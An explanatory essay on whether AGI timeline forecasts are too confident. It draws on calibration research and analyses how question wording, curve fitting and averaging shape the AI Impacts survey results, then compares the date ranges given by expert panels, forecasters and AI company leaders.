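# Are AI timeline and AI risk estimates too confident? What calibration research implies

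## What does it mean for a forecast to be too narrow?

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work, often give a range of years and a probability that AGI will arrive within it. Since the 1960s, psychologists and decision theorists have asked people for similar ranges for quantities they didn't know, from the length of the Nile to next year's stock return, and compared the answers with the true values. The ranges are usually too narrow for the confidence people attach to them. It is harder to establish whether published AGI ranges are also too narrow, because nobody can yet compare them with an outcome.

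Suppose someone is 80% confident that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2035. This range is called an 80% interval, and by convention it runs from the forecaster's 10th percentile to their 90th, leaving a 10% chance on either side. If AGI arrives in 2038, the forecaster has missed but was not necessarily overconfident, since someone whose 80% intervals are exactly as wide as they should be still misses one time in five. It takes more than one forecast to tell whether the forecaster's intervals are too narrow or the miss was bad luck.

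### Coverage, calibration and bias

Suppose a manager gives an 80% interval for how many months each of ten projects will take. The table compares these ten intervals with two invented sets of outcomes.

| Project | 80% interval (months) | Outcome, case A | Outcome, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–18 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 9–17 | 20 (late) | 6 (early) |
| 3 | 20–28 | 17 (early) | 16 (early) |
| 4 | 14–22 | 19 | 15 |
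| 5 | 6–14 | 3 (early) | 4 (early) |
| 6 | 30–38 | 33 | 36 |
| 7 | 12–20 | 22 (late) | 7 (early) |
| 8 | 24–32 | 18 (early) | 20 (early) |
| 9 | 8–16 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 16–24 | 31 (late) | 7 (early) |

Coverage is the share of a set of intervals that contain the true value. Here it is four in ten in both cases. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency over many forecasts, so a calibrated manager would average eight in ten. If the projects are independent, a calibrated manager would score four or fewer only about 0.6% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A score of six would be much weaker evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated manager would score six or fewer about 12% of the time.

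The two cases have the same coverage but need different corrections. In case A, the misses fall on both sides because of overprecision, which means the intervals are too narrow for the confidence attached to them. Extending each interval by three months at each end raises coverage to eight in ten, while shifting all ten earlier or later by the same amount never raises it above six in ten. In case B, every miss is early because of bias, which is error in one direction. Moving all the intervals five months earlier raises coverage to eight in ten without widening them.

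Widening the intervals would also fix case B, but it would require adding four months at each end, which would double the length of every interval and make the forecast less sharp, meaning less concentrated. Among calibrated forecasts, sharper ones are more informative. A range from one month to ten years would contain every outcome in the table but would not help anyone plan. Low coverage therefore does not by itself show that ranges are too narrow. A forecaster whose AI dates are repeatedly too late may need earlier dates more than wider ranges.

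### What the experiments found

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that you got five quiz questions right when you got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against other people. People also make the opposite errors, underestimating their scores on easy quizzes and ranking themselves too low on hard ones. Overprecision is giving too narrow a range. Its size depends on how the question is asked, but Moore and Healy knew of no format that made people's ranges too wide instead. In the experiments they reviewed, 90% intervals contained the right answer less than half the time.

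The classic demonstration is *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (2013), by Alpert and Raiffa, which first circulated in 1969. They asked students, most of them at Harvard Business School, for percentiles of quantities the students did not know. Half of the true values should have fallen between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but twice as many fell outside that range as inside, according to a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). The students did worse at the extremes. In two of the groups, 39% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%, and 23% still did after a round of detailed feedback. Alpert and Raiffa did not think it was enough to tell everyone to widen their ranges, because people and questions varied so much.

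Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that some intervals were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Expertise does not seem to help much. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, asked information technology professionals and students the same questions. The professionals centered their ranges closer to the truth but also made them narrower, so their ranges contained the truth about as often as the students' did. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years and found that the executives' 80% intervals contained the realized return 36% of the time.

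On one reading, much of this narrowness comes from how the question is asked. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote, cites an experiment that asked for 80% intervals in two ways. When people gave a single range, it contained the truth 39% of the time. When they gave the endpoints separately (a number they were 90% sure was too low, then one they were 90% sure was too high), the range contained the truth 57% of the time, even though the two requests are logically the same. A comment under the essay adds that most interval studies do not reward people for honest ranges. These are fair reasons to distrust any single figure for the size of the effect, but the effect remains, since 57% is still well short of 80%.

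### When calibration improves

Weather forecasters are the standard counterexample. In the 1970s Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for ranges for the next day's high temperature. In one experiment with 432 forecasts, 54% of the temperatures fell inside the ranges meant to hold half of them, and 79% fell inside the ranges meant to hold three quarters. The forecasters predicted the same kind of quantity day after day and learned the result within a day.

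Geopolitical forecasters can come close to good calibration. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Confidence exceeded accuracy by only 3%, and by 1% among people who had both worked in online teams and taken a short training course. The course, which taught them, among other things, to ask how often similar events had happened before, took about an hour and halved overconfidence over the following year. Moore and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier long-term survey of political experts who stayed overconfident, and who had lacked practice, incentives for accuracy and, probably most important, timely and unambiguous feedback. However, the tournament asked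 for probabilities of events, not ranges. Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers than when they gave intervals, so the format may partly explain the tournament's results.

Feedback doesn't guarantee good calibration either. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968 by professionals who regularly learned how their forecasts had turned out. On average, they were 53% confident but correct only 23% of the time.

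Forecasts also seem more likely to be too narrow when the outcome is further away. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares economists' squared errors with the variance of their own stated distributions. The ratio should be one if the stated uncertainty is accurate. For horizons under a year it was below one, so the economists were, if anything, slightly too cautious. For horizons of one to two years it was between two and four. Since width scales with the square root of variance, those distributions would have had to be about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. The estimates are rough, and for inflation they are compatible with no overconfidence. Squared error also includes bias, so some of the excess may come from forecasts that were off in one direction. Still, economists in the same survey were cautious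 at six months and overconfident at eighteen, and AGI forecasts often look much further ahead than that.

### Why one AGI forecast cannot be miscalibrated

Unlike a temperature forecast, a forecast of when AGI will arrive concerns an event that happens at most once. The answer may take decades, and no forecaster has had a chance to practice on it. Strictly, a single such forecast can't be miscalibrated, because calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. Some thinkers even doubt that a unique event has a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace that doubt to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, and contrast it with the Bayesian practice of treating a probability as a person's degree of belief, which can apply to a Greek exit from the eurozone as well as to a coin toss. On the Bayesian view, "80% by 2035" has a clear meaning, but there is still no frequency to compare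 it with.

A critic can object to a single range on other grounds. An outcome far enough outside the range is evidence that it was too narrow. Arrival in 2038 would be weak evidence against a range of 2027 to 2035, but arrival in 2090 would be strong evidence if the forecaster had given such dates almost no weight. Before the outcome is known, a critic can examine the forecaster's record on other questions and the reasoning behind the range. If the range leaves out a possibility that the forecaster takes seriously when asked, it is too narrow by the forecaster's own standards.

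Collecting AGI dates from hundreds of people does not solve the problem. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems showing that coherent forecasters should always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if the events are independent. A hundred AGI dates all concern the same event, so there is only one outcome to check them against. The executives' 13,300 forecasts have a milder form of this weakness, since everyone surveyed at the same moment was forecasting the same market. Even separate AI milestones share causes, such as investment and the supply of chips. If these links made a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals for ten milestones either all right or all wrong, the chance of missing all ten would be one in five, compared with about one in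 ten million if the milestones were independent.

The experimental finding therefore applies to AGI dates only by analogy. People give ranges that are too narrow on questions with known answers, so they probably do the same on a question whose answer nobody knows. The analogy is stronger because AGI forecasts have a long horizon and forecasters lack practice at making them. It is also stronger because Ben-David and colleagues found that the executives they studied were most miscalibrated when the market was most uncertain.

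Several findings would weaken the inference from these experiments to AI forecasts. The most direct would be good coverage by AI forecasters on earlier questions that also ran for years. Another would be that AI dates came mostly from formats that produce less overprecision, such as asking for the probability of arrival by a fixed year. If past AI forecasts had missed almost entirely on one side, that would point to bias, and the experiments on width would be less relevant. The tasks also differ, because a person guessing the year of Mozart's birth may misremember a fact, which can't happen with a future event like the arrival of AGI. I would not put much weight on that difference, though, because the executives did badly at predicting stock returns, which were also in the future.

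### Where the width of a date range comes from

People often know that they are ignorant and still give ranges that are too narrow. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) asked for distributions over quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Someone who had memorized the census figures would still be unsure about one worker, since commutes vary. Someone who had not should be more unsure, since they could also be wrong about the typical commute. Yet participants' distributions were hardly wider than the real ones, so they had allowed for variation in the world but not enough for their own ignorance of it. Alpert and Raiffa had begged their students to "Admit what you don't know!" According to Soll and colleagues, people do recognize what they don't know, but have no idea how much to widen their distributions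 to reflect it.

A rule from probability theory gives the missing step. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. When several views of a question are in play, the total variance equals the average variance within each view plus the variance between the views' means. In symbols, with T for the arrival date and V for the view that is right:

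Var(T) = E[Var(T | V)] + Var(E[T | V])

One forecaster might expect AGI in 2030, with a standard deviation of two years, and another in 2040, with a standard deviation of four. A forecast that gives the two views equal weight has a mean of 2035 and two sources of variance. The variances within the views are 4 and 16, which average 10. The means are each five years from 2035, which adds 25. The total variance is 35, so the standard deviation is about 5.9 years. Counting only the uncertainty within each view would give about 3.2 years, which is too narrow.

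If both distributions are bell-shaped, the first forecaster's 80% interval is about five years long and the second's is about ten. Pooling, which means combining several people's distributions into one, gives an interval from about 2028 to 2043. The same calculation applies to a single person who is torn between two models of AI progress. Whether either forecaster should adopt the wider range depends on how much each should trust the other's forecast.

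Real distributions over AGI dates are rarely bell-shaped. They have a long tail of late dates, partly because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed indefinitely. Uncertainty about the pace of progress also lengthens this tail, because halving the pace adds more years than doubling it removes. If the remaining work would take 12 years at the expected pace, starting from 2027, AGI arrives in 2039. Doubling the pace brings that forward six years to 2033, while halving it delays AGI twelve years to 2051. A forecaster with a range of 2027 to 2035 will therefore often have a median nearer 2030 than the midpoint of 2031, and widening the range equally at both ends would push the early end into the past. Percentiles are also safer than variances for dates like these, because anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving has no finite mean or variance to report, but can still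 name a median as long as that probability is below one half.

Ambiguity in the milestone also widens a forecast. "Nearly all cognitive work" could mean 90% of tasks or 99%. The comparison could be with a typical worker or the best expert, and the test could be a laboratory demonstration or a product that is cheaper than hiring someone. A forecaster who was certain that AI would reach the 90% mark in 2029 and the 99% mark in 2034 would have no doubt about the technology, but would still need a five-year range if asked only about "AGI". In the variance rule, each definition acts as a further view with its own mean. Fixing the definition removes this part of the width without anyone learning anything new about AI, so a narrow range for a precise milestone may be better justified than a wide range for a vague one. Vagueness also makes forecasts harder to score. If AI passes the looser test in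 2029 and the stricter one in 2037, a forecaster who said 2027 to 2035 can cite the looser test to claim the forecast was right, while a critic can cite the stricter one to count it as wrong.

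## How widely do AI researchers' AGI dates spread, and how much depends on the wording?

AI researchers disagree by decades about when machines will be able to do all human work, and changing the wording of the question also moves their typical answer by decades. The evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It surveyed people who publish in leading AI venues, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the latest results.

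The effect of wording is easiest to see in the 2023 answers, because *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) presents the raw responses before any curve fitting or averaging. The answers are from October 2023, so they are out of date as forecasts, but they still show how much dates from the same group of researchers depend on the question.

### Two milestones and two ways of asking

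AI Impacts asks about two versions of the end point. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

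An occupation is either a set of tasks or one complex task, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or at most shortly after it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 wave, makes a similar point.

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Half the respondents get the fixed-probabilities form, which asks how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years form, which asks for the chance that the milestone will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for occupations and FAOL). Someone with a settled view would give matching answers to both, so a person who thinks the chance reaches 50% in 20 years would also say 50% when asked about the next 20 years.

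According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts assigns question versions at random but shows each respondent only one of the two forms throughout, to reduce confusion. The groups should therefore hold the same views on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions.

AI Impacts combines all the answers about a milestone into one curve. The curve for HLMI reached 50% in 2061 in the first wave, about 2060 in the 2022 wave and 2047 in the 2023 wave. The curve for FAOL reached 50% in 2164 in the 2022 wave and 2116 in the 2023 wave. Both dates moved much earlier in one year, but AI Impacts had also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six, so a different mix of people may account for some of the change. In 2023, researchers still put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, a gap larger than either shift, although FAOL should come at about the same time or earlier.

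### What researchers answered in 2023

The tables give the median answer to each question, with the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers in brackets. The brackets show how much researchers disagreed with one another, not how much uncertainty each one expressed.

| Years until the chance reaches... | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 (2–20) | 20 (7–50) | 50 (15–100) |
| FAOL | 40 (10–100) | 70 (20–200) | 100 (35–500) |

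| Chance of arrival within... | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% (0–50%) | 30% (4–75%) | 50% (10–95%) | not asked |
| FAOL | 0% (0–10%) | 2% (0–30%) | not asked | 10% (0–60%) |

Researchers disagree widely even when they answer the same version of the question. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, 15% said 7 or fewer and another 15% said 50 or more. When asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, some thought it nearly certain and others gave it a 10% chance.

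The answers also depend on the form of the question. When researchers were given probabilities and asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. When others were given years and asked for probabilities, the median chance at 20 years was only 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years. The median time to a 10% chance also doubled, from 5 years to 10. A straight line between the first group's median answers gives a chance of about 77% at 40 years, compared with the second group's 50%.

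Both groups put the 50% date four times as far away as the 10% date, so the fixed-years answers were later but, in proportion to the distances involved, no less precise over this part of the range. The effect of the question's form therefore looks more like bias than a change in confidence, at least up to the 50% point. The answers can't be compared beyond that point because the fixed-years HLMI question stopped at 40 years, where the median answer was 50%.

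The fixed-years answers also implied later dates for FAOL. The median fixed-probabilities answer was 40 years for a 10% chance, while the median fixed-years answer was a 10% chance within 50 years. AI Impacts did not ask about later years, so the typical fixed-years respondent did not give a 50% date for FAOL.

The choice of milestone makes an even bigger difference. When researchers were given a probability and asked for a date, the median 50% date was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL. When they were given a date and asked for a probability, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Depending on which set of answers they saw, a reader would conclude that researchers thought full automation by 2043 was quite possible or that they had almost ruled it out.

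The form of the question matters even for modest milestones, such as Adamczewski's example of when machines will be able to do a retail salesperson's job. Among researchers who named years, about 85% thought there would be an even chance of this by 2043 or earlier. Among those who gave chances for fixed years, the median for 2043 was 50%, so about half gave an even chance or less. The fixed-years form also produced later predictions for the survey's other milestones.

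### Median answers are not one person's range

The median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years each come from a separate ranking of the answers, so the three numbers may come from three different researchers. The range they span, 2028 to 2073, therefore may not match a typical researcher's 80% interval.

| Researcher | 10% | 50% | 90% | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | 20 years | 100 years | 98 years |
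| B | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| C | 20 years | 40 years | 50 years | 30 years |
| Median of the column | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 30 years |

The medians of the first three columns match the survey's and span 45 years. None of the three researchers gave a 45-year interval, and two gave much narrower ones. In another group, the distance between medians could just as easily understate the typical width. Finding the typical width of individual ranges requires calculating each person's width first and then taking the median, which is possible here because Adamczewski's open-source code comes with the survey data.

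The same caution applies to comparisons over time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 wave, gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL. By 2023 the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years, so the gap between the 10% and 90% answers had fallen from 150 years to 60. Researchers may have become much more confident about when full automation would arrive. But the medians could also have moved closer together because the people with the widest ranges changed their minds, or because different people answered.

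### The effect of wording is as large as the stated uncertainty

The medians still give a rough scale for judging the effect of wording. Switching from fixed probabilities to fixed years moves the 50% date for HLMI by 20 years, more than the 15 years between the 10% and 50% answers in the fixed-probabilities group. Switching from HLMI to FAOL moves the 50% date by 50 years, more than the 45 years between the 10% and 90% answers for HLMI. The median answers range from 5 to 50 years for HLMI and from 40 to 100 years for FAOL, an overlap of only a decade.

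The implication for a single researcher depends on why the answers differ. Suppose a researcher would give the HLMI answers to one question and the FAOL answers to the other, and can't say which set is better. If both questions are about the same event, the researcher has two competing views of one date, and their range should cover both. Giving each set of median answers equal weight, and interpolating between them, produces an 80% interval from roughly 8 to 94 years. That is about 85 years wide, compared with 45 for the HLMI answers and 60 for the FAOL answers.

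If the questions describe different events, the ranges don't need this widening. A researcher might think that machines will be able to do every separable task decades before they can do every job, because a job also involves judgment, responsibility and dealing with the unexpected. The definitions barely allow this distinction, but respondents may have drawn it anyway. Each range could then be about right for the event respondents had in mind, and readers would be wrong to treat both as dates for "AGI".

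This defense does not apply to the gap between the fixed-probability and fixed-year answers, because both groups saw the same definition. A researcher who would answer "20 years" on one form and "40 years" on the other would be contradicting themselves. Each researcher saw only one form, so we can't tell from the survey which ones would have done this. But with random assignment and samples this large, presumably many would have.

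### Why the answers move

AI Impacts defends its sampling method in its FAQ, and the defense is mostly persuasive. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people, everyone from six publication venues whose contact details it could find. It offered payment and kept the invitation vague, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions. About 15% took part, compared with 4% in a more recent survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way. Nearly everyone who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

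The sample was still biased, because people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier. A representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates. But this bias would not have caused the gap between the groups, because AI Impacts assigned people to them at random. That leaves the wording as the only plausible cause, which strengthens the case against taking any one of the dates at face value.

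AI Impacts lists among its survey's main limitations that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". It deliberately words the questions in several ways because earlier waves showed that framing affects the answers, and using only one version would have hidden the problem. AI Impacts also argues that policymakers have to act on some view of the future, and that rough guesses from many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. That is a reasonable case for running the survey, but it doesn't make the width of any particular range more trustworthy.

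One possible cause is anchoring, meaning that people give answers closer to the numbers mentioned in a question. In the fixed-probabilities form, researchers have to name a year by which the milestone is 90% likely, even if they aren't sure it will ever happen, and 50 or 100 years are natural choices. In the fixed-years form, the same researchers can put 10% next to each year. This would explain why fixed years lead to later dates and why nearly all the median answers are round numbers. Changing the years in the question would test this directly. If anchoring is at work, researchers asked about 5, 10 and 20 years should give a different chance for year 20 than researchers asked about 20, 50 and 100. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical in every wave, which makes the waves comparable but means that the survey cannot provide this test.

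Many researchers probably also have no settled view and make up an answer on the spot, since few of them forecast for a living. Adamczewski notes that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree. But unsettled views alone would make some answers earlier and others later. The fixed-years answers are consistently later, so there must be another cause.

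A more formal version of the same idea uses imprecise probabilities. On this account, a person who is deeply unsure has a set of distributions over dates, some fast and some slow, and no way to weigh them against each other. When asked for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50%, they might name the first year in which any of the distributions reaches 50%. When asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years, they might give the lowest chance that any of the distributions assigns. If the fastest distribution reaches 50% after 20 years and the slowest after 40, the person would answer "20 years" to the first question but would not answer "50%" to the second until it asked about 40 years. This is the pattern in the HLMI medians. However, the account explains the pattern only if people lean toward the fast distributions for the first question and the slow ones for the second. Nothing in the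 theory rules out the opposite, which would reverse the gap.

None of these three explanations accounts well for the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since the survey asked about both milestones in both forms. It is more likely that respondents understood the two questions differently. Even a careful review of AGI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), says that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's instructions exclude adoption. If respondents made the same mistake, they would have added years for companies to buy the machines and for regulators to allow them.

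The context of the questions also differed. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could make HLMI look earlier, but it can hardly explain a gap of this size. To bring a 30% chance within 20 years down to 2%, disruption would have to prevent full automation in about 14 of every 15 futures in which it would otherwise arrive by then. The order of the questions may matter more. The FAOL group had just given dates for particular occupations, which may have made it easier to imagine work that machines would struggle with. The phrase "every task" doesn't bring particular jobs to mind in the same way. If so, the HLMI group overlooked obstacles they would have taken seriously if reminded, and their dates were too early by the standard of their own beliefs. But thinking about hard jobs could also have made the FAOL group's dates too late, and we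 can't tell from the survey which group was closer to the truth.

The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of causes. Many researchers have only loose views about dates, the form of the question shifts those views earlier or later, and the two milestones bring different obstacles to mind. If so, a researcher's 10% and 90% answers reflect their doubt after settling on one way of thinking about the question, but leave out their doubt about which way is right.

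### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent gave only three points, but the published results are smooth curves that cover every year. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each response and then averaged the curves. A gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, allows for a long tail of late dates. Its two adjustable numbers let it pass through two points exactly, but usually not three.

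Fitting the curve therefore altered the researchers' answers. The software chose the gamma distribution with the smallest total squared error, Σ(p − q)², where p is the probability the respondent gave at each point and q is the probability on the curve. This formula gives the same weight to a gap between 50% and 55% as to a gap between 94% and 99%, though the second is far more serious because it cuts the chance of a late arrival from 6% to 1%.

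Adamczewski describes a respondent who thought that a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in five thousand. The squared error at that point was only about 0.01, so the software produced a curve that missed it but matched the other two points. In the poorest fits, the curve always missed the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% answer. Errors at the two ends matter most here because those answers define the 80% interval. A measure of a researcher's confidence taken from such a curve would partly reflect the effect of the software.

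There are two remedies. One is to fit the gamma distribution with a different penalty, the log loss, which grows steeply when a curve turns a small chance into almost none:

L = −Σ[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The other remedy is to use a more flexible curve that passes through all three points, as Adamczewski does. Neither changes the combined results much. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski was still somewhat puzzled that the poor ones mattered so little. The gamma fit therefore gives good reason to distrust some individual curves, but it does not explain the width of the published forecast.

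Even a curve that fits a person's answers perfectly is a guess beyond the last answer. The median fixed-years answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. If one person gave those answers, a Weibull curve and a lognormal curve, both common choices for waiting times, could each pass through the last two points and stay below 1% at 10 years. The Weibull curve reaches 50% after about 140 years and 90% after about 280. The lognormal curve reaches 50% after about 230 years and 90% after more than 1,000. The three answers don't favor either curve. Adamczewski found that changing the type of curve, including to a Weibull, had little effect on the combined forecast. But for a person who gave these answers, a 50% or 90% date depends as much on the analyst's choice of curve as on the answers.

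### Averaging can widen or narrow the result

AI Impacts combines the respondents' curves by averaging their probabilities for each year. If one person gives a 10% chance by 2050 and another gives 70%, the combined chance is 40%. Averaging the years that people gave would be useless because a few enormous answers distort the mean. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

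Adamczewski prefers to combine forecasts by taking the median probability for each year rather than the mean, and the choice affects the width of the resulting interval. If 101 researchers were each certain of a different year from 2030 to 2130, the mean probability would climb steadily over the century and give an 80% interval of about 80 years. The median probability would stay at zero until 2080 and then jump to 100%, so the interval would have no width. Taking the mean turns disagreement between people into uncertainty about the date, whereas taking the median discards most of that disagreement. In this example, a reader couldn't tell from either curve that every researcher was extremely overconfident.

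The real data show the same pattern, though less dramatically. Adamczewski compared the two methods for HLMI, FAOL and four individual occupations, using the same gamma curves each time. The median was lower than the mean in early years and higher in later ones, so it always produced a more concentrated forecast. For FAOL, this is because in 2080 and 2100 one large group of researchers has probabilities near zero and another has probabilities near 100%.

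The headline figures vary accordingly. They are given here as the years in which the combined chance reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Combined forecast for 2023 | 20% | 50% | 80% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 | 792 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

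The last row comes from Adamczewski's preferred analysis. Its range is narrower than the others even though it covers both milestones, but this can't be attributed to the median alone, because he merged the two questions as well as changing the method of averaging. He reports very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years.

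Another candidate is the geometric mean of odds, which responds more strongly to extreme opinions than the ordinary average does. If two people give 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1%. This sensitivity is useful if the person has good reason for such a low number, but harmful if they are overconfident. The method fails on this survey because a single answer of 0% or 100% forces the combined answer to the same extreme. Adamczewski got around this by capping the extreme answers. He found that the ordinary average was roughly equivalent to treating every probability below 10% as 10% and every probability above 90% as 90%, which is odd for a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

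The choice of method therefore determines whether the combined forecast looks cautious or confident, and none of the methods shows whether individual researchers leave enough room for error. The published graphs can add to the confusion because they show a 95% confidence band around the average curve, and this band is narrow because the sample is large. It indicates how much the average would vary if AI Impacts surveyed another sample of similar researchers. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, even the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

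Adamczewski recommends that anyone citing the survey give at least two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single median year. He would also combine the two milestones, HLMI and FAOL, since people who can choose between them tend to choose the earlier one. AI Impacts left FAOL out of the main figure when it first announced the 2022 results. It acknowledges in *2022 ai expert survey results* that this biased the figure, because respondents had given much later dates for FAOL in 2016. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

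## How wide are the date ranges of panels, forecasters and company leaders?

Researchers in the AI Impacts survey and people who forecast AI regularly tend to give date ranges that span decades, while leaders of AI companies usually name a window of a few years.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts every month from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 results. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, combines the forecasts of about 1,900 people into one distribution. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord collected the distributions of several individuals and added his own. One belongs to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly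 automates AI research. Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their dates much earlier in November 2026, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The company dates come from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that affordable AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 50%: 2039–2065, if before 2100 |
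| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | First general AI system, under a four-part test that includes robotics | November 2030 | 50%: March 2028–October 2036 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80%: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 80%: 3 to 100 years, or about 2029–2126 |
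| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Same as Kokotajlo's, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the author |
| Amodei | February 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | "Possibly" 2026 or 2027 | "Almost certainly no later than 2030" |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Same | None | 90% within ten years |
| Hassabis | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | None | Two to three years, with no probability |

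### What the LEAP dates assume

LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It also asked for the year in which this would happen, and the experts' dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 all assume that it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

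The dates therefore leave out every future in which AGI fails to arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts those futures back:

P(AGI by year t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year t, given AGI before 2100)

| By the year | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Linear interpolation between these points puts the overall chance at 25% in about 2042, 50% in 2057 or 2058, and 75% in about 2091. The 50% interval widens from 26 years to roughly 50, and the median moves seven years later. An 80% interval would end when the overall chance reached 90%, which does not happen this century.

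This is an approximation, since the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. The panel might also take a while to agree that AGI had arrived, which would make the dates later than those for AGI itself. The milestone is also somewhat ambiguous, because a footnote describes it as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

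The range also seems to leave out disagreement between experts, because the published quartiles describe a typical expert rather than the whole panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation across all the panel's questions. If this held for the variance in AGI dates, a pooled distribution would have a standard deviation about 1.4 times a typical expert's.

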